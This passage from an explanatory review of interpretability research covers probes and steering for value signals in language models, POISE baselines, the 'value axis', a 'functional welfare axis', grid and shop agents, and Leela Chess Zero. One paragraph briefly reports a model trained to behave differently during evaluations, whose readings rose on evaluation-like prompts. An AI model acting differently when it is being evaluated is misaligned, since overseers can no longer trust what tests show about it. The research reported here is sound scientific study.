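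where γ is almost 1. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, its error is about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors, using only paragraphs where the chance of success changed by more than 0.3. Again a small share of the coordinates did nearly as well as the full set, and Xu and colleagues call them *dopamine neurons*. In examples they show, one such coordinate peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The predictions were weak on average, with a rank correlation of 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model.

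The probe was still good enough to guide a search. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and the search kept the one with the highest predicted error. Over three models, this solved 72.3% of MATH500 problems, against 66.1% when the search picked among the candidates at random and 67.3% when it used the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct. Here a signal of the chance of success serves as an option's value, because the search program compares the options before choosing one. The experiment doesn't show that the model makes this comparison when it writes alone.

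The name "dopamine" also suggests more than these neurons are known to do. In the cached-value rule, a prediction error changes a stored value, so the agent acts differently next time. A language model's weights stay fixed while it writes, and although its dopamine neurons may respond to a setback, nobody has shown that they update a stored value. Xu and colleagues describe the names as analogies.

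### Training a model with its own estimate of success

Training offers another use for such a signal. When developers train a model by policy gradient, they usually subtract a *baseline* b, the reward they expected on that prompt, from the reward R that a response actually received. The policy then changes in proportion to

(R − b) ∇ log π(response | prompt)

where ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the response more likely. If the model usually answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a right answer counts as +0.3 and a wrong one as −0.7. On a question it gets right only 10% of the time, a right answer counts as +0.9. The baseline makes learning steadier without changing its average direction, provided it doesn't depend on the response it is judging.

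A good baseline takes a lot of computation. Some methods average the rewards of many responses to the same prompt, which leaves room for fewer prompts in each batch. Others train a critic as large as the language model, which roughly doubles the computation. In Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation (POISE), Choi and colleagues instead fitted a linear probe to activations that the model computes anyway, taken from the end of the prompt and the end of its reasoning. They also gave the probe the average entropy of the model's token choices, which measures the model's uncertainty.

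The model's reasoning can reveal whether its answer is right. A probe that detected a correct response would predict a reward near 1, and subtracting that prediction would cancel the reward the model should be learning from. POISE therefore has the model write two independent responses to each prompt and uses the activations from each to set the baseline for the other. Removing this safeguard lowered the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.1 to 40.7. A single-response version that used only the prompt's activations reached 47.5, and training with a full-sized critic reached 49.3.

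Choi and colleagues also trained two models on six kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, and tested them on 17 benchmarks. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% with POISE, compared with 56.8% with DAPO, a leading method that uses eight responses per prompt, and 56.4% with a simpler method that used the paired response's reward as the baseline. OLMo-3-7B averaged 49.9% with POISE, 48.0% with DAPO and 48.3% with the simpler method. These gains are modest. The probe's accuracy stayed stable as the policy changed. In other tests, probes also predicted success in a model with 120 billion parameters, often more accurately than a separate critic, though these probes had the advantage of seeing the model's reasoning. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, so it is unclear how well the method would work with vaguer rewards.

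POISE gives good evidence that a model's activations contain information about its chance of success on a prompt, but it does not show that the model uses that information. The training algorithm uses the probe's prediction as a baseline, and the finished model answers questions without the probe. The baseline also cannot rank responses to the same prompt, because it is meant to estimate the same expected reward for all of them. In reinforcement learning terms, it estimates a state value, whereas a cached-value account needs action values.

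### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a signal in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B that is best described as confidence in the current course. They wanted text in which a player is at first unsure whether it is on the right track and then learns that it is, so they used a guessing game. The player rewrites paragraphs to meet a secret requirement, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt scored +1 or −1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 300 of these games so that the player discovered the requirement at a chosen point.

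Jiang and colleagues then ran the games through Qwen3-8B and took the activations from the first new paragraph after the discovery, in which the player meets the requirement on the first try. They subtracted the average activation over the tokens before the word or symbol that meets the requirement from the average over the tokens after it, then averaged this difference over all the games to get the *value axis*. In the example of the dash, the axis runs from the activations before the dash, when the player has yet to earn the point, to those after it, when the player has earned it.

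The axis distinguished the two parts of the paragraph with an AUC above 0.95 in games with 25 new requirements. The tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked only position might also do well on this test. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include features specific to how they built it, so its behaviour in other tasks is more informative.

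One of those tasks was the AIME, a demanding mathematics competition. After the model attempted each of 455 problems, Jiang and colleagues asked it whether its answer was correct. Activations lay further along the axis for "yes" than for "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *in*correct, so the axis does not simply track the word "yes". Before the model replied, positions along the axis already separated high from low stated confidence with an AUC above 0.75.

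The model wrote ten solutions to each problem. In 1,584 of the 4,550 solutions, it used a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", which Jiang and colleagues counted as *backtracking*. These solutions had lower readings on average, and the reading fell sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering the model by adding the axis to its activations made it more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed, and less likely to backtrack. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. In 225 programming problems, adding it also led the model to write shorter code with fewer comments, while subtracting it produced rambling comments. Steering at several neighbouring layers gave similar results.

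These effects concern how the model proceeds, and skipping checks does not make its answers more likely to be right. It could easily make them less so. The programming problems also suggest that the axis is a poor measure of correctness. Jiang and colleagues compared readings for correct solutions with readings for altered versions. Shuffling the lines lowered the reading most, by about one standard deviation. Replacing variable names with single letters came next, at about 0.7 standard deviations, although a program still works if its variables are renamed consistently. Real bugs and syntax errors, which do stop a program from working, lowered the reading less. The axis seems to respond at least partly to whether code looks orderly and familiar.

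Later training can also shift the axis. Jiang and colleagues scored more than 57,000 prompts people had sent to chatbots. Requests to extract information from a supplied text made up 33% of the quarter with the highest readings and none of the quarter with the lowest. The lowest quarter included questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The base model did not show this pattern. Training Qwen3-8B on correct answers to one benchmark raised its readings on new questions from that benchmark but not on questions from a different one.

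In another model, trained to behave differently during evaluations, the axis gave higher readings for prompts that resembled an evaluation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluations with reward, or that what counts as doing well may be clearer in an evaluation. Only the first explanation involves something like learned value.

### Reward and punishment in a neutral maze

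Readings in mathematics and code mix the effect of reward with everything the model already associates with good work. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tried to remove those associations. They used reinforcement learning to train several language models to move through mazes drawn in emoji. A set square brought a reward, a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt marked the ordinary path. None of these emoji has much emotional meaning. David Africa's *functional-wellbeing* lists the reward sizes for one version of the experiment as +20 for the set square, −10 for the card index and −0.1 for each step on the path.

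For each kind of square, Han and colleagues averaged the activations at moves that led there and subtracted the average for the other moves. This gave them a reward vector and a punishment vector, which they tested on tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely, and it pointed in a similar direction to representations of negative emotions. Steering with it led models to describe themselves in negative terms, refuse requests, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects. They conclude that both vectors lie on a *functional welfare axis*, which represents how well or badly the model is doing relative to its goals. They use "functional" to limit the claim to behaviour, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

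Han and colleagues repeated the training with the two emoji swapped, in case the set square was a slightly more cheerful symbol than the card index. The effects followed the reward, not the symbol. The effects also largely remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by copying examples, so the direction is not specific to learning from reward. A model that learns to imitate moves towards the set square can acquire much the same association as one that is rewarded for reaching it.

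The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, but the way they were calculated could explain some of this. With only two kinds of square, the vectors would have been exact opposites. There were three, so the angle depends on where the averages lie. If all three averages were equally far apart and the two subtracted averages had equal weight, the cosine between the vectors would be −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite. Han and colleagues checked this by subtracting only the average for the ordinary path. Equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors were still nearly opposite.

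Africa's replication gave mixed results. In the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, the cosine was +0.15 early in training and later reached −0.86, close to the original result. In Qwen3-4B it was −0.54, only slightly more negative than equal spacing would give. In Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze, it was +0.09. Africa suggests that the axis appears in models that learn the task, but with only one Llama run, the result there could also be due to the difference between model families.

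When Han and colleagues added vectors from a maze-trained model to the activations of the original model, which had never seen the maze, they again found effects on sentiment, confidence, refusal and backtracking. As expected, the axis did not distinguish the rewarded and punished emoji in the original model. Maze training therefore seems to have linked a new symbol to a direction that already influenced the model's behaviour.

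Readings along the reward vector also reflect more than confidence. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, they were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, even when Han and colleagues compared answers the model gave with similar confidence. In that respect, the readings track success. In the maze, they come closer to learned value, because the vectors come from particular moves and reflect what those moves lead to. But a planning model that expected to land on the set square could produce the same activations as one with a cached value for the move. A devaluation test could help tell the two apart. If the reading before the move stayed high after the square was devalued, that would count against planning.

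### Teaching a model to prefer a word

The experiment that bears most directly on learned worth is a small one about vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues made 50 copies of Qwen3-8B and trained each to favour a different word, such as "accordion", when asked to pick from a short list. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs consisting of a preferred response w and a rejected response l. It minimises

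−log σ(β [log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l)])

where π is the probability the model now gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of w relative to l. No part of the procedure asks the model to estimate a reward. DPO is not a policy-gradient method, since it learns from fixed pairs of responses and not from rewards for the model's own attempts. But here too, the choice can change without the model ever storing what the choice is worth.

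Training raised the average rate at which the models chose their trained word from 27% to 88%. Jiang and colleagues then placed each listed word in the model's reply and checked which one gave the highest reading on the value axis. For ten of the models, they also took readings from the words in the user's list, which the model processes before it chooses.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
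|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the trained word (50 models) | 27% | 88% |
| Trained word has the highest reading in the reply (50 models) | 21% | 36.2% |
| Trained word has the highest reading in the reply (10 models) | 24.1% | 35.9% |
| Trained word has the highest reading in the user's list (10 models) | 19.3% | 20.2% |

Measurement partly explains the gap between 88% and 36.2%. Words' readings differ for reasons unrelated to preference, which can hide a real change. Suppose the readings of four words follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Raising one word's average by 0.4 would increase its chance of having the highest reading from 25% to about 36%. Other measurements confirm that training had a specific effect. The rate rose in 44 of the 50 models, and when Jiang and colleagues put the trained word into ordinary sentences, its reading rose about 25 times as much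 as those of control words.

But a change of this size could not produce the model's choices. In the same example, the trained word's average would have to rise by more than two standard deviations for its reading to be the highest 88% of the time. Differences between words would affect a model that chose by comparing these readings just as they affect the experimenter's comparison, unless the model could correct for them. The timing also doesn't fit a cached value, which would have to be available for comparison in the list. The readings hardly changed there, and rose in the reply, after the model had chosen a word.

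Steering experiments support the same conclusion. In the original model, before any preference training, Jiang and colleagues changed the activations at one option in the user's list and counted how often the model selected it. Moving the activations up the value axis did not make the model select that option more often. The selection rate was highest, at about 38%, with almost no steering and fell with stronger steering in either direction.

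Jiang and colleagues then tried a second direction, the *boundary axis*, which compares whole paragraphs. It runs from the paragraph in which the player first satisfies the secret requirement, before learning that it was right, to the next paragraph, after it has received +1. Steering an option up this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. After preference training, the trained word also scored highest on the boundary axis more often, both in the reply and in the user's list. They interpret the boundary axis as a general sense of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win the user's approval, and the value axis as the model's confidence in its own course.

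The boundary axis is therefore the better candidate for learned worth, though not yet a strong one. Steering raised selection by only 6.4 percentage points, across ten words. The instruction in these tests was to pick the item that "stands out to you the most", so a direction that only made a word more noticeable could have the same effect. The two paragraphs that define the axis also differ in more than worth, since one follows a successful attempt and comes later in the conversation.

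The word experiment is evidence against one candidate signal of cached value, the value axis. A model can acquire a strong preference while its reading on this axis barely changes where the options appear, and raising the reading there does not make an option more attractive. A high reading while a model persists with a devalued action is therefore not good evidence of an outdated action value, since it might only mean that the model was proceeding confidently.

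Despite this result, the trained models may still have stored a value for their words, either along the boundary axis or along a direction nobody has examined. The result also does not support habit strengths, which grow through repetition alone, because training always favoured the word it strengthened. The trained word never lost its value, so the experiment cannot explain why a model might keep using a word after it is devalued.

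Learned preferences can still affect confidence. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the trained models to use their preferred word when naming functions and variables in a program. The models wrote fewer comments and shorter code than they did with control words, much as they had when steered towards higher value. In models trained to avoid a word, using it had the opposite effect. Using a word that training had favoured therefore made the models proceed more confidently with a task where the word was irrelevant. If the same happens with actions, an agent that has taken a previously rewarded step may become less likely to reconsider the next one, even if confidence did not influence its choice of the first step.

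The steering tests used the original model, so they do not show what drives the choice after training. A next step is to lower the boundary reading at the trained word in the user's list and see whether the model still picks that word 88% of the time. If the rate fell towards the original 27%, and lowering the value axis instead caused no similar fall, that would show that the preference depends on something close to learned worth.

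## Networks that represent a better action and choose another

In some networks, the mismatch between value signals and choices goes further than in the word experiment, because a probe ranks one action first and the policy picks a worse one. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Aghzal, Pan and Yao) calls this *value-policy dissociation*. A network that had registered a devaluation but kept acting as before would show this dissociation, so it might be a sign of habit. The studies in this section did not devalue an outcome that a network had learned to work for. They test whether networks represent a better action when they make ordinary mistakes in navigation, shopping and chess.

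### A small grid and a simulated shop

Luo and colleagues tested three language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. In the first task, Grid, the model moves one cell at a time across a 5 × 5 grid and must reach a goal within 24 steps. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but each prompt lists every cell seen so far as free or blocked. The models reached the goal on 13%, 58% and 55% of 1,400 maps respectively, and often got stuck moving back and forth. In the second task, WebShop, the model is given a shopping request, searches a simulated online shop, clicks on products and buys one. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the purchase fits the request.

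To label the moves in Grid, the team used the shortest path to the goal:

V(s,a) = −d(sₐ, g)

Here sₐ is the cell that move a leads to, g is the goal, and d is the number of steps between them on the map known so far, with unseen cells counted as free. A move that leaves the agent three steps from the goal has a value of −3. A linear probe predicted the values of the four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

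WebShop has no map from which to calculate values, so the team had the model continue from each candidate product 40 times and averaged the final rewards. For each pair of products, a linear probe used the activations at their identifiers in the prompt to predict which one had the higher average. The table gives the share of decisions in which only the probe, only the policy, both or neither favoured the better action.

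| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only policy right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

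In Grid, only the probe was right in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, and only the policy was right in 0.1% to 1.8%. This imbalance adds little information beyond the two accuracies. For the smallest model, the probe was right in 97.9% of states and the policy in 41.4%. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect only the probe to be right in 0.979 × 0.586 = 57% of states, and only the policy in 0.021 × 0.414 = 0.9%. We need to explain how a linear probe can do so well on the activations of a model that does so badly.

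The percentages also depend on which decisions the team counted. An agent in a loop keeps returning to the same states, so one mistaken preference may account for many of the mismatches. In WebShop, the team kept only pages on which the model clicked at least two different products in 48 samples. This selected decisions on which the model's choices already varied, and its policy favoured the better product 49% to 55% of the time, close to chance.

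### Reading a value or working one out

The Grid label is a distance that can be calculated from the map. A linear probe recovered all 25 cells of the map from the activations without error in 72% to 80% of states. The value probe might therefore decode an evaluation that the model had made, or it might compute one from the map.

Luo and colleagues address this by comparing the probe with Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal if nothing were in the way. Manhattan distance is too short where a known obstacle forces a detour, but the probe still ranked the moves well in these cases. A second probe, trained to predict the distance to the goal from every cell in the grid, was also much more accurate than Manhattan distance on the cells that required a detour. They take these results as evidence that the model computes value internally.

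The comparison rules out a probe that relies only on the positions of the agent and the goal, but not one that also uses the obstacles, which the prompt lists and Manhattan distance ignores. However, a linear probe can't calculate every detour from a plain list of obstacles. Suppose the agent and the goal are at opposite corners of a 2 × 2 block in the middle of the grid. If either of the other two cells is free, the goal is two steps away, but if both are blocked, the way round takes six. A linear formula adds a separate contribution for each blocked cell, so its best predictions are 1, 3, 3 and 5 steps, each one step off the true distances of 2, 2, 2 and 6.

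The probe's success on detours therefore suggests that the activations hold more than a list of obstacles, but not necessarily distances. A layer with thousands of activations contains many combinations of map features, and a probe may add up enough of them to approximate a distance that the network never computed. Leeftink and colleagues used a baseline that predicted the label from the true state of their system. A stricter baseline here would predict the probe's label from the true map, but with a model that can combine map features.

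Even if a network represents the true distance to the goal, that doesn't show it represents value. If the researchers wrote in the prompt that the goal cell was now a trap, every distance would stay the same, but moving closer would become the worse choice. The probe should then reverse its ranking only if it reads value rather than distance. The WebShop label avoids this problem because it consists of rewards from the model's own continuations. But those rewards depend on how well a product fits the request, and ranking products by the words they share with the request was a strong baseline. A model could represent how well each product fits without comparing what each click is worth.

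The Grid results show that the information needed to choose well reaches the middle layers in an easily readable form. They are weaker evidence that the model had ranked the moves before it chose. A short program could find the best move from the text of the prompt in every state where the model is wrong, but that would not show that the text contains action values the model ignores.

### Steering with natural differences in value

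Another test is to steer the models by editing their activations. Edits along the probe's readout direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices, which is not surprising, since a probe's weights serve partly to cancel noise. Luo and colleagues therefore measured how activations change when value changes and based their edits on those measurements, a method they call *Natural Value Transport* (NVT).

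For Grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. For each pair i, they recorded the change in activations, Δhᵢ, and the change in the four distances that the probe decoded, Δvᵢ, after subtracting the average change. They then fitted a matrix B to minimise

Σ wᵢ ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where wᵢ is the weight given to each pair and λ penalises large entries in B. To make one move look better and another worse, they multiply B by the desired change in value and add the result to the activations, scaled by a strength α. In WebShop, Δv is the difference in average reward between two products on the same page, and Δh is the difference between the activations at their identifiers. The edit adds half of the resulting vector to one product and subtracts half from the other.

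As controls, they steered along the readout direction at two strengths, one calibrated from the probe and the other matching the length of the NVT edit. They also tried random vectors of that length and a shuffled version of NVT. For each edit, they measured how much the log-odds of the probe's preferred action rose per unit of α. NVT raised the log-odds most consistently, particularly in later layers. The calibrated readout edit had little effect at any layer, and the longer one raised them at some layers, with no consistent pattern across tasks. Neither the random nor the shuffled edits reliably reproduced the effect of NVT.

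However, an NVT edit may change more than value. In Grid, the two prompts in every training pair differ in an obstacle, so an edit that lowers a move's represented value may also partly recreate the activations of a prompt with an obstacle. The model could then avoid the move because it represents the route as blocked, without using value at all. The shuffled control can't rule this out, because shuffling the pairs removes the link with obstacles as well as the link with value.

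The team then steered whole episodes. At each decision, the probe identified the action it ranked highest and NVT pushed the model towards it.

| Task and model | Result without steering | Result with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% success | 30% success | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% success | 64% success | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 59% success | 68% success | 37.3% |
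| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 reward | 0.501 reward | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 reward | 0.458 reward | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 reward | 0.452 reward | 55.1% |

Every result improved, but the Grid tests used only 100 maps, and the six extra successes for GPT-OSS-20B could easily be chance. The probe also chose some Grid moves directly, because when the model proposed a move into a known obstacle or off the grid, the team replaced it with the valid move that the probe ranked highest. The probe was trained on the researchers' labels, so the gains show that outside steering can influence the model's choices through these activations, but not that the model makes choices through them when nobody is steering it.

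### Chess solutions that disappear in the final layers

The neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a *policy head*, which gives each legal move a probability, and a *value head*, which predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In normal play, the engine combines both with a search that tries out moves and evaluates the resulting positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) mainly studies the moves that the policy head prefers without search.

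To find out what the network would play after each of its 15 layers, they used the *logit lens*. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head. In a tournament between the resulting policies, their Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 at the output.

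Sandmann and colleagues then looked at puzzles with one clearly winning move. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, an intermediate policy ranked that move first but the final policy did not. They kept only those in which the network, given the first move, assigned each of its later winning moves a probability above 50%. In one puzzle, the winning rook sacrifice had a probability of 88% after the eleventh layer and 61% after the fourteenth, but only 12% at the output, where a more cautious rook move ranked first with 40%.

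Some solutions may reach first place in an intermediate layer by luck. The earlier layers favour aggressive moves, and 78% of the lost solutions are captures and 77% are checks, so a layer could rank the right move first without looking ahead. Two findings suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network dropped the solution only at its last processing step. The network also seems to look ahead in these puzzles, as earlier research had found in puzzles it solves. Sandmann and colleagues cut a single connection that passes information about a later move back to the first one, using puzzles where they had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer ranked the solution first. The cut removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network.

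At the moment of choice, the value head agrees with the policy, as Sandmann and colleagues point out. Before the move, it gave average chances of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. The apparent dissociation emerged when the researchers made each move on the board and ran the network again, which amounts to one step of search. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head then gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy preferred. The average chance of a win rose to 75.6% after the correct move, and in the puzzle with the rook sacrifice it rose from 4.5% to 97.9%.

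This is how a state value should behave, because it depends on the moves the policy is likely to make. The policy gave the solution an average probability of 16.9%, and the value head put the chance of a win after that move at 75.7%, so the solution contributes 12.8 percentage points. Adding the other moves brings the total to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. The value head thus estimates the result of following this policy rather than of playing the best move, and its output does not separately indicate that the solution is better. The final layers override an earlier preference among moves, and such a preference can exist without an estimate of reward.

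To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured how the moves favoured by each layer would change the position. They used features such as king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with a hand-written evaluation. For each feature c, they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after move m) − c(before)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This fits the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of which involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of them, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

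The researchers then calculated the change in activations that would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction after the fourteenth layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the settings. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly missed. Random directions had a much smaller effect.

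The recovery is good evidence that a preference for safe play helps cause solutions to lose first place. It is weaker evidence that steering only recovers solutions the network had already found, because with the same edit the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Making the network more aggressive should help with puzzles whose answers are often sacrifices, whether or not it had already found those answers.

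Leela's training would not have rewarded the cautious move in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the network's training targets, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They conclude that the network learned a preference that works in most positions and applies it in rare ones where it fails. The final layer does help on other puzzles. Among those the full network solves, the policy read one layer earlier finds the right first move only 76.7% of the time. The preference for safety resembles a habit in that it persists where it no longer helps, but it applies to a broad class of moves, unlike the habits in the lever experiments. It is not known whether the late layers store an estimate of the value of safe moves.

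### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

A policy can also choose badly because the network misrepresents the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found signs of this in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that Luo and colleagues tested. They gave it fully visible grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, trained a small neural network to decode each cell's contents from the model's activations, and worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map. If the model acts on the decoded map, many of its errors are sensible choices based on poor information, and the policy is not ignoring a better evaluation in those cases.

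Two things weaken the evidence for this. On average, 86.9% of the moves were among the best on the real map, a higher share than on the decoded map, so the model probably uses information that the probe misses. A wrong move can also look right on a wrong map by chance. In nearly open grids, where two moves are often equally good, 88.4% of mistakes were correct moves on the decoded map. In mazes, where usually only one move is best, 37.4% were, and a random guess would match about a quarter of the time.

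The two studies are compatible because their decoded maps differed so much in quality. In the 5 × 5 grids, where the prompt listed known obstacles by their coordinates, a linear probe identified 96% of the cells from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. In 11 × 11 grids drawn with symbols, a linear probe identified only 39%. The same model could fail at one task because it lacks a good map and at another despite having one.

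Arghal and colleagues also found an error that looks more like habit. In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, but in others the researchers kept the key and removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards it. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A stored value for keys, a tendency to approach them, or a routine of fetching the key first could each explain the error, and the experiment was not designed to tell these explanations apart.

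Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the mismatch directly, again in GPT-OSS-20B, on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They did not define value by distance to the goal. They inferred it from the model's own choices, by looking for values g under which those choices would be most likely if

p(a|s) ∝ exp g(s′)

where s′ is the situation that move a leads to. The *belief-action gap* is the difference in g between the best move and the one the model chose, averaged over the situations that the probes consider possible. It fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the probe for the model's position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring choices into line with the available information without producing a sharper picture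 of the situation.

The inferred values are a weak basis for this conclusion. In situations held out from fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, where guessing would give 25%. If the inferred values are wrong, the model will seem inconsistent even if it acts perfectly on its real values, so part of the fall in the gap may be due to the better fit after reasoning. The method is also unsuited to detecting habits, because g comes from the model's choices and a cell that the model enters out of habit will therefore seem valuable.

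Okcu and colleagues got more direct evidence by also asking the model about its surroundings. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. They also interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it name a move. The preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six of the model's answers about the current situation stayed correct. The choice can therefore get worse without any detected error about the facts, though correct answers about the surroundings don't show that the model had evaluated the moves.

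Editing the activations rarely produced the intended move. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction, and replacing the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced it in 20.8%. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a linear probe could read a model's assessment of whether it could solve a problem, but steering along the probe's axis left the solutions unchanged. The networks may still use the information. When Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place, patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers at once always did.

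### Why a dissociation fits all three accounts

Once the pellet is worthless, turning right at the fork is worth 0.6 and turning left is worth nothing. Suppose a probe trained on these new values ranks right first, controls show that the network computes them, and the network still turns left. This rules out two of the innocent explanations for a failed devaluation test: that the network hasn't registered the pellet's loss of worth, and that it hasn't connected the pellet with turning left. It also rules out a network with only one set of action values, all out of date, because the probe would find no new values in it.

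Even when the probe correctly shows that the network represents turning right as better, the result doesn't identify what drives the left turn. The cause could be an older estimate of reward. A network with both a planner and cached values, like the brain in Daw and colleagues' account, might calculate 0.6 for turning right while a cached 0.9 for turning left controls the choice. A probe trained only on the new values wouldn't reveal the 0.9. The cause could equally be a habit strength of 0.8 with no estimate of reward behind it. Or the left turn could be the second step of a sequence that began before the fork, so that the network computes the new value but doesn't use it until the sequence ends.

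A task's design can sometimes provide evidence that a model isn't following a stored sequence of actions. In Okcu and colleagues' grid task, each prompt showed only the current situation, not earlier moves. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the model was partway through a series, so its mistakes are unlikely to be later steps of a stored sequence. The WebShop prompts list the actions so far, so the model could be following a stored sequence there. In both tasks, the evidence on this question comes from the prompt, not from the mismatch between probe and policy.

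A policy that shows a dissociation may still be using the new value. Suppose an agent combines reward estimates with habit strengths, as in Miller and colleagues' model, and habit adds 4 to the log-odds of turning left. At the temperature of 0.22 used earlier, the new values add 0.6/0.22 = 2.7 to the log-odds of turning right. The agent then turns left 78% of the time, so a researcher who recorded only its most likely action would count a mismatch. Without the new values, it would turn left 98% of the time, so they affect the choice even though habit outweighs them. Some of Leela's forgotten puzzles show the same pattern. In one, a checkmate in two moves, the final policy gave the solution a probability of only 5.8%, but cutting the look-ahead connection lowered it to 1.0%.

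## Telling a plan from a stored action sequence

A probe for value cannot show whether a network is partway through a stored sequence. Researchers can look for the sequence more directly by training a probe to predict an agent's later moves, but this probe could succeed whether the network is following a plan or a stored sequence. Suppose an agent walks down a passage to the fork and turns left, towards the pellet. If a probe can read "left" from the activations while the agent is still in the passage, the network may have worked out that turning left leads to the pellet, or it may have started a stored sequence, "walk, then turn left", and not yet reached the second step.

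A network's activations might predict a later action even if the network had neither a plan nor a stored action sequence. If the agent always turns left at the end of a particular passage, anything in the activations that identifies the passage also predicts the turn. Probes of the raw input and of an untrained network help to rule this out, but they don't distinguish plans from stored sequences.

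### What to change, and when

To tell a plan from a stored sequence, a researcher has to change something and see whether the later moves change too. If the pellet becomes worthless before the agent sets off, a planning agent should work out a different route, and the probe should read "right". Repetition fixed the steps of a stored sequence, so devaluing the pellet can't change them. In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, the agent may decide not to start the sequence, but if it does start, the second step is still "left". A wall across the left turn, visible from the passage, would provide a similar test.

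The researcher can also wait until the agent has taken the first step and then change what it sees at the fork. An agent that chooses each action from its current situation can respond to the change, whether it uses planning, cached values or habit strengths, but one running a stored sequence should turn left anyway.

But some agents might plan once, at the start, and then follow the plan without checking it. They would also turn left after a change at the fork. Unlike habitual agents, they put their sequence together for this occasion instead of learning it through repetition. Only a change before the first step can reveal that difference, so a full test needs changes at both times.

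### Future moves in chess

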